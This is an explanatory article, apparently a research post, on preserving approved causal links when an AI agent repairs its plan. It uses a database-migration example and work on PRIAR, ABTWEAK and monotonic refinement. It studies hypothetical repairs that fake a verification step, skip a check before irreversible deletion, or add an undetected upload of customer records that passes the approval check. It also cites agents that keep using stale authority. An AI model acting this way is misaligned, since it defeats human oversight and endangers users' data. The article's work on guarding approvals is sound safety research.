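# Preserving approved causal links and subgoals when an AI agent repairs its plan

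## Approved plans, causal links and four ways to repair one plan

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a planner is a program that takes the current state of the world, a goal and a list of available actions, and looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Plans often break during execution because a problem, such as a missing file or a locked door, stops the remaining steps from working. The agent can then replan, which means making a new plan from the current state, or repair the plan, which means changing it while keeping part of it. Research on plan repair goes back to the 1970s, and most of it concerns the planning effort saved by not starting over.

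Software agents that run on large language models can now edit databases, send messages and run commands. Some ask a person to approve a whole plan once instead of approving every action, so the person reads a few lines rather than several hundred commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of how such agents obtain permission, gives two examples. In ACE, a research design, the user makes a single decision about an abstract plan, whose high-level steps are filled in with detailed actions later. Devin, a coding agent, stops for approval of its plan and again when its code is ready for review. Because the person agreed to the plan as it stood, any later change raises the question of what must stay the same for the approval to hold.

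Agents already get this wrong. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of agent failures based on a corpus of incidents, describes agents that keep using authority after the conditions under which it was granted have changed, without anyone renewing it, narrowing it or returning it to the user. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review of permission systems, lists checking authorization across alternative plans as an open problem. It suggests that an agent should look for a workable plan within its current grant and ask the user separately for any expansion. It is difficult to specify when an agent must seek re-approval, which means returning a changed plan to the user because the original approval no longer covers it.

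*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EffectMatch, a strict system that controls which changes an agent's operations may leave in a database or online service. Before an operation runs, the application states which changes it accepts. This approval can be used only once, and only for the current task state and plan revision. For example, the application might approve changing invoice 4711 from pending to paid. If somebody then blocklists the vendor, the approval lapses, even though the command has not changed. If the database also writes a notification that the application did not approve, EffectMatch rolls back both changes. In tests on 206 public business tasks, it allowed every clean execution and stopped every incorrect commit the researchers tried. Because approval is tied to the plan revision, a repaired plan needs new approval. This is safe, but the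 agent also has to ask again when it only repeats a failed step.

The opposite extreme, in which the approval covers any plan that still reaches the goal, is equally simple but flawed. Explaining the flaw requires an example and some terms from planning research, which has long had a way to record why each step is in a plan.

### Preconditions, effects and causal links

A precondition is a condition that must be true before an action can run. An effect is a condition that the action makes true (adds) or makes false (deletes). A subgoal is a condition that the plan must bring about on the way to its final goal.

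A causal link records that one step, the producer, makes a condition true for a later step, the consumer, that needs it. Austin Tate introduced causal links in the 1970s for his planner NONLIN. *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (Noor and Siddiqui, 2026) defines them by two requirements: the producer must come before the consumer, and it must make true a condition that the consumer requires.

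The condition also has to stay true between the step that produces it and the step that needs it. A threat is a step that deletes the condition and could fall between those two, since many planners leave the order of some steps open. *Plan-Space Planning* (Nau, 2004) gives the example of a shopping trip to buy a drill at the hardware store and milk and bananas at the supermarket. Buying the drill requires being at the hardware store. Going to the supermarket makes that false, so the trip to the supermarket is a threat until the planner orders it after the purchase of the drill. In general, a planner can place the threatening step before the producer or after the consumer. If some of an action's details are still open, such as where to go, the planner can also fill them in so that the action deletes a different condition.

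Causal links have uses beyond the search for a plan. In *Rationale in Planning*, Polyak and Tate treat them as part of a plan's rationale, the record of why the plan is the way it is. They argue that an agent with this record during execution is better placed to correct minor violations itself, without referring them to the planner. They wanted agents to have more autonomy in uncertain surroundings, and the planner was another program. Whether an agent can use the same record to decide when it may act without consulting a person is a separate question.

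### The approved plan

Suppose an agent has to move a company's records from an old database to a new one and then shut the old one down. A person approves a plan with four steps. SNAPSHOT copies the old database. COMPARE checks the copy against stored checksums. LOAD puts the copy into the new database, and RETIRE takes the old database out of service. Each step would take many commands, so the plan is abstract in the sense above.

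| Step | Needs | Gives | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNAPSHOT | *old-online* | *snapshot* | |
| COMPARE | *snapshot* | *verified* | |
| LOAD | *snapshot* | *loaded* | |
| RETIRE | *verified*, *loaded* | *retired* | *old-online* |

At the outset *old-online* is true and the other conditions are false. The goal is *loaded* and *retired*.

Plan-space planning produces the causal links for such a plan while building it. It starts with an almost empty plan and adds steps, orderings and causal links until no flaw remains. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso's *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (2024) traces the approach to NONLIN and an earlier planner, NOAH. McAllester and Rosenblatt's *Systematic Nonlinear Planning* later turned NONLIN's procedure into a simple algorithm that is sound (any plan it returns will work) and complete (if a plan exists, it can find one). A flaw, as Nau describes it, is either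 a precondition that no step yet supplies or a threat.

The empty plan has two dummy steps, START and FINISH. START has no preconditions, and its effects are the facts true at the outset. FINISH has no effects, and its preconditions are the goal. For the database, the planner could proceed as follows.

FINISH needs *retired*. RETIRE gives it, so the planner adds RETIRE and records a link from RETIRE to FINISH. RETIRE brings two needs of its own, *verified* and *loaded*. FINISH needs *loaded* as well, and a single LOAD can serve both, with one link to each. COMPARE supplies *verified*. COMPARE and LOAD both need *snapshot*, and again one SNAPSHOT serves both. SNAPSHOT needs *old-online*, which START gives. No precondition is now open, and the plan has seven links:

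1. START → SNAPSHOT, carrying *old-online*
2. SNAPSHOT → COMPARE, carrying *snapshot*
3. SNAPSHOT → LOAD, carrying *snapshot*
4. COMPARE → RETIRE, carrying *verified*
5. LOAD → RETIRE, carrying *loaded*
6. LOAD → FINISH, carrying *loaded*
7. RETIRE → FINISH, carrying *retired*

The planner must still check for threats. Only RETIRE deletes anything, and it deletes *old-online*, the condition on link 1. RETIRE would threaten that link if it could fall between START and SNAPSHOT, but it comes after LOAD, which comes after SNAPSHOT. The plan is therefore complete. The planner leaves COMPARE and LOAD unordered because either order works.

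The person would presumably care most about link 4, which records that the old database goes out of service only after a check on the copy.

### Goal regression for one action

Planners can also reason backward without storing links. Goal regression asks what must be true now for a goal to hold after some later action. For a single action the procedure is short. Take the goal, remove whatever the action adds, and put in the action's preconditions. If the action deletes something that the goal still requires, regression fails, because no state beforehand could save the situation. Writing G for the set of goal conditions and a for the action:

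R(G, a) = (G − add(a)) ∪ pre(a), provided that a deletes nothing in G.

Regressing the goal {*loaded*, *retired*} through the action RETIRE gives {*verified*, *loaded*}. If both of these conditions hold just before RETIRE runs, the goal holds just after. Regression removes *retired* because RETIRE adds it, keeps *loaded* because RETIRE does not, and includes RETIRE's preconditions, *verified* and *loaded*. RETIRE also deletes *old-online*, but the goal does not mention that condition. If the person had also asked for the old database to stay online as a fallback, regression through RETIRE would fail.

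The result gives the conditions that must hold but doesn't identify which step makes them true. This matters for later systems that repeat the calculation backward through a whole partially ordered plan, or use it to set the goal of a repair.

### Four repairs

Just after SNAPSHOT finishes, the snapshot is lost, perhaps because its disk fails. No step in the plan caused the loss, so reordering the steps could not have prevented it. Links 2 and 3 are now broken, because COMPARE and LOAD both need the snapshot. The old database is still online, and four repairs are available.

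- **Repair 1** repeats SNAPSHOT and then carries on with COMPARE, LOAD and RETIRE.
- **Repair 2** runs FETCH-NIGHTLY, which has no preconditions here and also gives *snapshot*, by fetching last night's backup. COMPARE, LOAD and RETIRE follow.
- **Repair 3** repeats SNAPSHOT but replaces COMPARE with SET-FLAG, an action without preconditions that simply asserts *verified*. LOAD and RETIRE follow.
- **Repair 4** runs STREAM, which needs *old-online* and gives *loaded* by copying records straight across, and then FORCE-RETIRE, which needs only *loaded* and gives *retired*.

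A plan validator is a program that simulates a plan and reports whether every precondition and the final goal hold. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes one that began as a tool for the 3rd International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans. Much of the paper deals with quantities that change continuously, such as the charge in a battery. For plans made of instantaneous steps, the validator starts from the initial state. At each step, it confirms that the preconditions hold in the current state, then removes the facts the step deletes and inserts the facts it adds. The plan is valid if every step passes and the last state satisfies the goal.

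Such a validator detects the original failure. When it simulates the remaining steps COMPARE, LOAD and RETIRE from a state in which only *old-online* is true, the simulation stops at COMPARE because *snapshot* is missing. With repair 1, the simulation runs to the end. SNAPSHOT can run because *old-online* is true, and it produces *snapshot*. COMPARE then produces *verified*, LOAD produces *loaded*, and RETIRE, with both its preconditions true, produces *retired*. Repair 2 is the same except that FETCH-NIGHTLY produces *snapshot*. In repair 3, SET-FLAG produces *verified*, and RETIRE can run as before. In repair 4, STREAM can run because *old-online* is true, and it produces *loaded*, the only precondition of FORCE-RETIRE. All four runs end with *loaded* and *retired* true, so the validator accepts all four repairs.

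This is not a defect in VAL, because a validator takes only a description of the actions, an initial state, a goal and a plan. Without the plan that the person approved, it has nothing to compare the repair with. Howey and colleagues later had VAL suggest fixes for flawed plans, but the person might still refuse a fix that makes a plan executable.

### What the repairs change

The repairs differ in which subgoals and which of the seven causal links they keep from the approved plan. The count below treats steps with the same name as the same step.

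| Repair | Subgoals left out | Approved links that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1: repeat SNAPSHOT | none | 7 of 7 |
| 2: FETCH-NIGHTLY | none | 4 of 7 |
| 3: SET-FLAG | none | 5 of 7 |
| 4: STREAM, FORCE-RETIRE | *snapshot*, *verified* | 0 of 7 |

Repair 4 is the easiest to catch because it never brings about *verified*, so the old database goes out of service with no check at all. The requirement for a check disappears when FORCE-RETIRE replaces RETIRE, since regressing the goal through FORCE-RETIRE leaves {*loaded*}, while regressing it through RETIRE left {*verified*, *loaded*}. The repair also drops *snapshot*, but the person may not mind, because a snapshot was only a means to the other conditions. Streaming followed by a proper comparison might be just as good, but a test that demands every approved subgoal would reject that too.

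Repairs 2 and 3 keep every subgoal and change a producer. In repair 2, FETCH-NIGHTLY replaces SNAPSHOT as the source of the copy. If nobody has written to the database since last night, the two copies are the same, so the change may be harmless. But if customers have been placing orders all morning, those orders are missing from the new database and the old one is gone. COMPARE would not detect the missing orders, because last night's backup can still match its own checksums.

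Repair 3 can do harm, because SET-FLAG makes *verified* true without checking anything. RETIRE needs *verified* because somebody wanted a check before an irreversible step. The simulation of repair 3 nevertheless ends in the same state as that of repair 1, with *snapshot*, *verified*, *loaded* and *retired* all true. Adding *verified* to the goal would therefore stop repair 4 but not repair 3. A method that Ghallab and colleagues describe for filling in an abstract plan would not stop repair 3 either. It treats the preconditions of the abstract steps like landmarks that the detailed plan has to reach in turn, and repair 3 reaches all of them. EffectMatch's comparison of outcomes, used alone, would probably also accept SET-FLAG, since COMPARE and SET-FLAG have the same effect, but the tie to a plan revision would stop it.

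The causal links show that SET-FLAG has replaced COMPARE as the step that supplies *verified* to RETIRE. But they show the swap in repair 2 in the same way, and a simple count of the approved links kept wrongly ranks the repair that fakes the check, which keeps five, above the one that uses last night's backup, which keeps four. A rule that forbids any change of producer would return both repairs to the person, while a rule that permits such changes would pass both unless it had another way to tell them apart.

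Repair 1 looks safe under any rule about links only if the second SNAPSHOT counts as the same step as the first. Noor and Siddiqui assume that every step in a plan is uniquely identifiable, even when the same action occurs twice. Under that assumption, the second SNAPSHOT is a new step, links 1 to 3 have changed, and repair 1 keeps the same four links as repair 2. A program therefore needs a rule for matching steps before it can compare links. Matching by name seems the better choice for approval, since a person who agreed to a snapshot would probably not object to a second attempt at it. This assumes that repeating a step does no harm, which is usually true of copying a database but not of sending a payment.

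There is also a limit to what links can record. Myers (2004), in *Toward a Theory of Qualitative Reasoning about Plans*, objects that this kind of causal reasoning requires every action's full preconditions and effects, which are unavailable in many applications, and that it leaves out several relations between parts of a plan that people may want to record. Here, for example, the links don't record the age of the backup. If the model had a condition *snapshot-current* that LOAD needs and that SNAPSHOT provides but FETCH-NIGHTLY does not, an ordinary validator would reject repair 2 without looking at the approved plan. Repair 3 could not arise if SET-FLAG were not an available action. Both precautions are sensible, but whoever writes the model has to think of them before the disk fails.

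## PRIAR: repairing a plan from a record of what each step supplies

Kambhampati and Hendler (1992), in *A validation-structure-based theory of plan modification and reuse*, describe PRIAR, a planning system that stores a plan's causal links and uses them to decide which parts of the plan to keep when circumstances change. They wanted to save planning effort, and their work doesn't involve approval. But PRIAR has to determine which parts of a plan depend on whatever went wrong, and an agent repairing an approved plan has to do the same.

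PRIAR builds on Tate's NONLIN, a hierarchical planner. The planner starts from high-level tasks and replaces each one with more concrete subtasks, following rules that the domain model's author wrote in advance. Each replacement is called a reduction. The result is a tree of tasks whose leaves are steps the agent can execute directly. In the database example, suppose the tree has one task for each subgoal (obtain a snapshot, verify it, load it, retire the old database). The planner reduced these tasks to SNAPSHOT, COMPARE, LOAD and RETIRE, and the individual commands are below those four.

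### Validations and three kinds of fault

A validation is PRIAR's version of a causal link. It is written ⟨E, s, C, d⟩, meaning that the effect E of a source step s satisfies the condition C of a destination step d. Link 4 of the database plan is ⟨*verified*, COMPARE, *verified*, RETIRE⟩. The effect and the condition are usually the same, but they can differ. For example, if a step requires B to be greater than 7, the fact that B equals 10 satisfies that condition. If B later turns out to equal 8, PRIAR can use the new fact to support the condition and leave the step unchanged.

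All the validations of a plan together form its validation structure, which explains why the plan should work. The structure is consistent if it passes three tests:

1. Every goal, and every condition that a step needs, has a validation supporting it. Otherwise a validation is missing.
2. For every validation, s really has the effect E, and no step that could fall between s and d makes C false. Otherwise the validation is failing.
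3. From the destination of every validation, a chain of further validations leads to a goal. Otherwise the validation is unnecessary.

The first two tests detect open preconditions and threats, the flaws that plan-space planning removes. The third finds steps that no longer contribute to the goal, which can have awkward results. Suppose the person decides to keep the old database, so *retired* is no longer a goal. RETIRE then has no purpose, and neither does COMPARE, because *verified* served only RETIRE. PRIAR would drop both steps and load the copy without checking it.

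All four repairs from the previous section pass the three tests, which, like a plan validator, take no account of the approved plan.

### Notes on the task tree

PRIAR attaches notes to every node of the tree so it can evaluate a local change without going through the whole plan. The notes for each node list the validations that its subtree (the node and everything below it) supplies to steps outside it, the validations that the subtree takes from outside, and the validations between outside steps that must persist while the subtree runs.

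COMPARE's subtree supplies link 4 (*verified* for RETIRE) and uses link 2 (*snapshot* from SNAPSHOT). Links 3, 5 and 6 must persist across it. COMPARE and LOAD have no fixed order, so while COMPARE is running, LOAD may still need the snapshot or may already have produced *loaded*. The commands below COMPARE must therefore not undo *snapshot* or *loaded*.

PRIAR computes these notes from the finished plan in time that grows with the square of the number of leaves. If the action descriptions are simple enough, a program can reconstruct a plan's links in polynomial time (time that grows as a fixed power of the plan's length), even when the planner kept no record of them. That would be useful for an agent whose language model writes plans without recording why each step is there.

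Each validation also has a level, the depth of reduction at which it first entered the tree. Kambhampati and Hendler treat the level as a sign of importance, because people who write hierarchical domains tend to settle the important conditions first and leave minor ones to later reductions. PRIAR assumes this ordering and doesn't check it. For an approval, levels could separate the links among approved steps, which enter near the top of the tree, from the links among the commands below, but they wouldn't reliably rank the approved links by importance. RETIRE's need for *verified* enters at the same depth as COMPARE's need for *snapshot*, although the person presumably cares more about the first.

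### How PRIAR repairs a plan

PRIAR begins a repair by comparing the old situation with the new one. It takes the old plan with its notes and marks which facts have disappeared, which are new, and which goals have been added or dropped. If the old plan comes from a different problem, PRIAR first has to map the objects of that problem onto those of the new one. When a plan breaks during execution, no mapping is needed, and PRIAR treats the current state as a new starting point. It then tries to reuse the entire plan, including steps that have already run, because the agent may have to repeat some of them.

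PRIAR next handles the validations that the differences affect. It removes any unnecessary validation, along with any subtree that no longer supplies anything outside itself. The subtree's inputs then become unnecessary too, so PRIAR can go on to remove earlier validations and subtrees. If a validation is missing, or if a failing one supports an ordinary precondition, PRIAR adds a refit task, a new high-level task whose only goal is to achieve the needed condition, such as "achieve *snapshot*". A new validation links this task to the step that needs the condition.

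The planner can test some conditions but not bring them about, so PRIAR cannot handle them this way. Kambhampati and Hendler call these filter conditions; one of their examples is whether an object is a block or a pyramid. When a filter condition fails, PRIAR goes up the tree to the task whose reduction introduced it, deletes everything below that task, and makes it a refit task. The planner then has to reduce the task in another way. The task keeps its old inputs and outputs as expectations for the new reduction.

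If the current state already supplies a condition the plan was going to achieve, PRIAR can also rely on the existing fact and remove the steps that have become redundant. For example, a *verified* flag left over from last month's migration could let PRIAR remove COMPARE.

The plan now has a consistent validation structure but contains unfinished tasks, which the planner fills in as it would any others. When the planner has a choice, PRIAR estimates how many of the remaining validations each option would disturb and how hard they would be to restore, then prefers the least disruptive option. In one example, the planner has to move block K out of the way and can put it on the table or on one of three other blocks. PRIAR recommends the table because that conflicts least with the rest of the plan.

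If the new reduction fails to supply something that the old subtree supplied, PRIAR adds another refit task. If it doesn't use something that the old subtree used, PRIAR deletes the link for it and any steps whose only purpose was to supply it.

### The lost snapshot

PRIAR can handle the lost snapshot described in the previous section without repairing the plan. During execution, it works out which steps the agent may run next. Under the rule in a correction at the end of Kambhampati and Hendler's paper, a step qualifies if its preconditions hold and so do the conditions that have to persist across it, with some allowance for steps in no fixed order. COMPARE and LOAD don't qualify because *snapshot* is false, and neither of RETIRE's preconditions holds. SNAPSHOT qualifies because *old-online* is still true, and having already run doesn't rule it out. The agent therefore takes the snapshot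 again and carries on, which is repair 1.

Both attempts use the same node of the tree, so all seven approved links survive. PRIAR thus counts a repeated step as the same step, as matching by name would. Kambhampati and Hendler warn that their approach suits one-off accidents but is inadequate for repeated failures, such as a greasy block that keeps slipping from a robot's fingers. It is presumably also inadequate when a faulty disk loses every snapshot.

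The other three repairs arise only after a worse accident. Suppose the failed disk was the only one with room for a snapshot, and free space is a filter condition of SNAPSHOT. PRIAR deletes SNAPSHOT and makes "obtain a snapshot" a refit task, whose new reduction is expected to use *old-online* and supply *snapshot* to COMPARE and LOAD. FETCH-NIGHTLY supplies *snapshot* but doesn't use *old-online*, so PRIAR deletes link 1 and returns repair 2.

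Now suppose there is room for a new snapshot, but the failed disk also held the stored checksums, which COMPARE needs to run. "Verify it" becomes the refit task. The only other action that gives *verified* is SET-FLAG, which doesn't use the snapshot, so PRIAR deletes link 2. It keeps SNAPSHOT, which still supplies LOAD, and returns repair 3.

If both the free space and last night's backup are gone, the planner cannot obtain a snapshot, so it backtracks over parts of the plan that PRIAR had kept. It may arrive at repair 4, or at STREAM followed by SET-FLAG and RETIRE.

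| Lost along with the snapshot | What PRIAR could return | Approved links that survive |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | repair 1 | 7 of 7 |
| free space | repair 2 | 4 of 7 |
| stored checksums | repair 3 | 5 of 7 |
| free space and last night's backup | repair 4, among others | 0 of 7 |

PRIAR would return every one of these as a finished plan with a consistent validation structure. Its preference for old validations affects which plans the planner tries first, but it does not exclude any. Kambhampati and Hendler consider this an advantage because the planner can still reach any plan it could have found from scratch, so PRIAR never makes a solvable problem unsolvable. But an approval needs a point where the program stops and returns the plan to the person, and PRIAR has no such point.

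The repair process does produce information that could help guard an approval. In repairs 2 and 3, the new step doesn't use an input that the old step used. FETCH-NIGHTLY takes nothing from the old database, which is why its copy may be out of date. SET-FLAG takes nothing from the snapshot, so it cannot have checked the snapshot. PRIAR deletes the unused links as unnecessary, but a program guarding an approval could treat them as a reason to ask the person.

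This rule would be looser than a ban on any change of producer, since it would allow a different comparison tool that reads the same snapshot. But SET-FLAG would pass if its description listed *snapshot* as a precondition, whether or not it read the copy. The rule would also send repair 2 back to the person even on days when the backup is current.

Kambhampati and Hendler came close to the problem of approval in their work on manufacturing, where specialised programs make their own commitments based on the current plan. They observe that a revised plan must then work for these programs as well as for the planner, and that the planner has to keep track of the constraints they impose. If a person takes the place of these programs, the approved links are constraints of this kind. PRIAR itself repairs a plan only to its own standard of correctness, and Kambhampati and Hendler were still working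 on handling the other programs' constraints.

### How much planning effort PRIAR saved

Kambhampati and Hendler tested PRIAR mainly in the blocks world, a standard test domain in which a planner stacks blocks in a given order. In about 80 sets of trials, PRIAR solved each problem both from scratch and by modifying an existing plan, with existing plans ranging from similar to dissimilar. They recorded processor time and the numbers of reductions and detected interactions between steps.

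Reuse saved between 30% and 98% of the planning time, and 79% on average. Kambhampati's earlier and shorter account, *A Theory of Plan Modification*, gives the lower end as 20%, but both papers give the smallest speedup as a factor of 1.5, which fits 30% better.

The savings grew with the size of the problem. Starting from a three-block plan cut planning time from 4.0 to 2.4 seconds for a four-block problem and from 1,758.6 to 77.1 seconds for a twelve-block problem. Starting from a ten-block plan cut the twelve-block time to 21.2 seconds, about 83 times faster than planning from scratch. The claimed speedup of one to two orders of magnitude depends on the larger problems, because an average saving of 79% is roughly a fivefold speedup.

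Planning time doesn't reliably show how much of the old plan survives. When PRIAR reused the three-block plan for the twelve-block problem, the planner still made 40 reductions, compared with 44 when planning from scratch. Most of the plan was therefore new, yet planning time fell by more than 95%. The published tables don't report how many validations PRIAR kept, which is the figure that would matter for an approval.

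### Why keeping the most can cost more

Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, asked whether a planner can count on saving effort by keeping as much of an old plan as possible. To allow a proof, they framed this as deciding, given an old plan, a new problem and a number k, whether some plan solves the new problem and keeps at least k steps of the old one.

In general, conservative modification is as hard as planning from scratch, and for some restricted classes of problem it is harder. Nebel and Koehler found a class in which planning from scratch takes polynomial time but conservative modification is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The result holds even if the old and new problems differ in only one goal condition.

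The proof turns a logical formula with true-or-false variables into an old plan and a new goal to show where the extra difficulty comes from. The old plan has two steps for each variable, one that destroys a token for "true" and one that destroys a token for "false". The new goal requires that at least one token survive for each variable and that the surviving tokens satisfy the formula.

A planner that plans from scratch can omit all of these steps, keep both tokens for every variable and easily satisfy the formula. A planner that must keep as many old steps as possible can drop only one step per variable, so it has to choose true or false for each one. Finding choices that satisfy the formula is a classic NP-complete problem.

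This worst-case result is consistent with PRIAR's measured savings, because reuse can still be fast on many problems. Kambhampati and Hendler also state that PRIAR's worst case is no better than planning from scratch. PRIAR avoids the problem of finding the largest reusable part of a plan, which Nebel and Koehler prove is in general at least as hard as planning itself. Instead, it keeps the parts it can easily identify as reusable, and it chooses them in polynomial time. Nebel and Koehler conclude that PRIAR does not modify plans minimally, although its designers describe the task that way.

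The test problems probably helped as well. Nebel and Koehler point out that the goal in each is a single stack, and that in a whole series of them the planner never has to put a block aside temporarily. They got less favourable results with two other reuse systems, SPA and MRL. On some blocks-world problems, SPA took more than five times as long to modify a plan as to make a new one, although they had left out the control functions that SPA offers for that domain. With MRL, reuse saved time on e-mail tasks but always took longer than planning from scratch in the blocks world, largely because of the time spent matching old objects to new ones. Repairing a plan that breaks during execution doesn't require this matching, since the objects stay the same.

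Nebel and Koehler accept conservative modification for replanning, where changing the old plan as little as possible may matter more than speed. Respecting a person's approval is one such case, but it need not require the agent to find the repair that keeps the most of the old plan. A program can check a finished repair against a list of approved links by confirming that each link is still present and that no step threatens it. This check takes polynomial time for simple actions. Finding a repair that passes may still be hard, but the agent can stop searching after a set time and ask the person.

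## ABTWEAK and ALPINE: keeping an abstract plan's links while adding detail

A program can easily check a repair against a list of approved links if the repaired and approved plans use the same steps. But an abstract plan leaves out much of what the agent will do. Suppose the new database starts out read-only. LOAD then has one more precondition, *writable*, and the agent must first run UNLOCK to satisfy it. The person who approved the plan saw neither the precondition nor UNLOCK, so a program that compares the detailed plan with the approved one needs a way to tell that UNLOCK is an ordinary detail and SET-FLAG is not.

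Approving an abstract plan's links requires a definition of exactly when a more detailed plan keeps them, and planning research from around 1990 offers one. That research builds on ABSTRIPS, a 1970s planner that gives every precondition a number, its criticality. ABSTRIPS first ignores all preconditions below some level and finds a short abstract plan. It then restores the ignored preconditions one level at a time and inserts steps to satisfy them. Yang and Tenenberg, in *ABTWEAK*, extended this method to plans whose steps are only partly ordered. They wanted faster planning, and they needed the definition to determine whether a planner can add detail without undoing the links it has already made.

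ABTWEAK keeps each abstract step as a single step in the detailed plan and inserts other steps around it. An agent that replaces SNAPSHOT with several hundred commands would also need a record, such as a task tree, of which commands belong to SNAPSHOT.

### Establishment, justification and monotonic refinement

Knoblock's *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning* defines establishment for plans whose steps are in a fixed order. Step α establishes p for step β if p is a precondition of β and α is the last step before β that has p as an effect. In a correct plan, no step between α and β can delete p, because nothing would restore it before β runs. An establishment is thus much the same as a causal link or one of PRIAR's validations, but a program can work it out from the plan alone.

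A step is justified if it contributes to the goal, directly or through other steps. A program finds the justified steps by working backward from FINISH, which counts as justified. Any step that establishes a condition for a justified step is also justified. In the approved plan, links lead from each of the four steps to FINISH, so all four are justified.

If the order of the steps is partly open, the program has to keep a little more. *Abstraction in Nonlinear Planning*, by Yang, Tenenberg and Woods, also counts a step as justified if it restores a condition that another step might have deleted, since the plan could fail in some orders without it. Orderings that keep a threat away from a link are justified too. COMPARE and LOAD don't affect each other, so their order makes no difference to the comparison.

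With these terms, Yang and colleagues define monotonic refinement. Take an abstract plan A at level i and a detailed plan D at the level below. Let Dᵢ be D without the preconditions whose criticality is lower than i, and let Jus be the operation that drops everything unjustified. Then D monotonically refines A if D solves the detailed problem and

Jus(Dᵢ) = A.

Their example is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs and may never put a disk on a smaller one. Three disks start on one peg, and the goal is to get the large one to another peg. The detailed plan has four moves: small, medium, small again, large. At the level where only the large disk's position matters, the first three moves establish nothing. Dropping them leaves the abstract plan, which is just the large disk's move.

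### Checking a repaired plan

The definition compares two finished plans, so it can also serve as a test for repairs. The program would proceed as follows:

1. List the steps the agent has already run, followed by the steps it proposes to run.
2. Delete every precondition that is below the level of the approved plan.
3. Work backward from the goal and drop every step that is not justified.
4. Compare the remaining steps and establishments with those of the approved plan.

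If they match and a plan validator accepts the remaining steps in full detail from the current state, the original approval covers the repair. Otherwise the repair goes back to the person. The list has to include the steps already run because a failure may come late. If the agent only has to retry RETIRE, for example, the proposed steps alone won't match the approved plan.

For repair 1, the list is SNAPSHOT, SNAPSHOT, COMPARE, UNLOCK, LOAD and RETIRE. The program deletes *writable* from LOAD's preconditions, so UNLOCK no longer establishes anything and drops out. The second SNAPSHOT is the last step to add *snapshot* before COMPARE and LOAD, so the first SNAPSHOT drops out. The remaining four steps are the approved plan. The other repairs give different results.

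| Repair | Steps left after step 3 | Matches the approved plan? |
|---|---|---|
| 1: repeat SNAPSHOT | SNAPSHOT, COMPARE, LOAD, RETIRE | yes |
| 2: FETCH-NIGHTLY | FETCH-NIGHTLY, COMPARE, LOAD, RETIRE | no |
| 3: SET-FLAG | SNAPSHOT, SET-FLAG, LOAD, RETIRE | no |
| 4: STREAM, FORCE-RETIRE | STREAM, FORCE-RETIRE | no |

The check returns yes or no, so it avoids the misleading count of surviving links. But like any rule that forbids changing the producer, it doesn't distinguish repair 2 from repair 3.

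Repair 1 passes only if the second SNAPSHOT can replace the first, as it does when steps are matched by name. Yang and Tenenberg's original definition allows this. It requires a one-to-one function from abstract steps to detailed steps, and each pair must be the same action once the low-level preconditions are removed. The function can therefore map to the second SNAPSHOT.

ABTWEAK's search is stricter than its definition. If the planner inserts a step between SNAPSHOT and COMPARE that adds *snapshot* again, it treats this as a violation, just as it would if the step deleted *snapshot*, and abandons that version of the plan. The planner can still reach a solution by another route if there is one. But an agent that has already run the first SNAPSHOT can't remove it from its history. A program protecting an approval should therefore apply the definition to the finished repair rather than the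 planner's rule.

Matching whole plans also reveals a fault that a list of link names would miss. Suppose the snapshot disappears after COMPARE has run but before LOAD, and the agent repeats SNAPSHOT and then runs LOAD and RETIRE. A validator would accept this repair, and all seven approved links are present by name. But COMPARE checked the first copy, and the agent would load the second. Working backward, the program keeps both SNAPSHOT steps because one supplies COMPARE and the other supplies LOAD. That leaves five steps, one more than in the approved plan, so the repair fails. The repair passes if the agent also repeats COMPARE, because the first COMPARE is then no longer the last step to add *verified*, and the program drops both it and the first SNAPSHOT.

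### What the check overlooks

The comparison doesn't include steps that drop out. An agent could therefore add SEND-COPY, which uploads the customer records to an outside server, and the repair would still match because nothing in the plan depends on the upload.

A stricter notion of refinement would catch this. *Characterizing abstraction hierarchies for planning* (Knoblock, Tenenberg and Yang, 1991) defined how solutions at different levels relate, and Knoblock's later version requires every inserted step to help satisfy a precondition that the abstract plan left out. UNLOCK meets this requirement, but SEND-COPY and the first SNAPSHOT don't, so the program would have to exempt steps that ran before the failure to keep that SNAPSHOT. The check would then miss a duplicate payment, because the second payment would make the first one unjustified, and the first would be exempt. A harmful step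 that also supplies some low-level condition would still pass.

The opposite problem arises if the person approved a step for a reason the links don't record. Suppose the plan includes EMAIL-STAFF before RETIRE, and no later step needs its effect. The definitions assume that every step in the abstract plan is justified, and EMAIL-STAFF isn't. The program would drop it from every repair, so no repair could match the approved plan, even one that sends the email. Adding *staff-told* to the goal would solve this, but somebody has to notice that it is missing.

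The result also depends on which conditions count as plan and which count as detail. If *verified* had a low criticality, COMPARE and SET-FLAG would both drop out of the abstract plan, and repair 3 would match an approved plan without a check. The simplest rule for approvals is to treat every condition the person was shown as part of the approved level.

### When two steps supply the same condition

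In a partly ordered plan, a condition may have more than one establisher. Suppose the approved plan has two checks, COMPARE and COUNT-ROWS, in no fixed order, and each achieves the condition *verified* for RETIRE. Either check could run last, so both are establishers.

In *Evaluating the Utility of Goal Protection and Search Strategies in Abstract Planning*, Woods, Yang and Tenenberg distinguish two rules for this case. The planner must protect every establisher of a condition under the strong monotonic property, and at least one under the weak monotonic property.

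The strong rule can exclude the only solution. In their counterexample, two unordered steps α₁ and α₂ both establish a condition for β in the abstract plan, and the only detailed solution runs them in the order α₁, α₂, β. The strong rule rejects this solution because α₂ adds the condition again between α₁ and β, which breaks α₁'s establishment. The weak rule accepts it because α₂ still establishes the condition.

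This affects approval because an agent that runs one step at a time has to put the two checks in some order. If COUNT-ROWS runs second, COMPARE becomes unjustified, and the four-step check would reject an agent that had done exactly what the person approved. The weak rule avoids this false alarm, but it treats the two checks as alternatives, so it would allow a repairing agent to remove COMPARE. ABTWEAK would keep both checks because it never removes an abstract step. The person probably wanted both, so a more precise model would give the checks separate effects, *sums-match* and *rows-match*, and make RETIRE need both.

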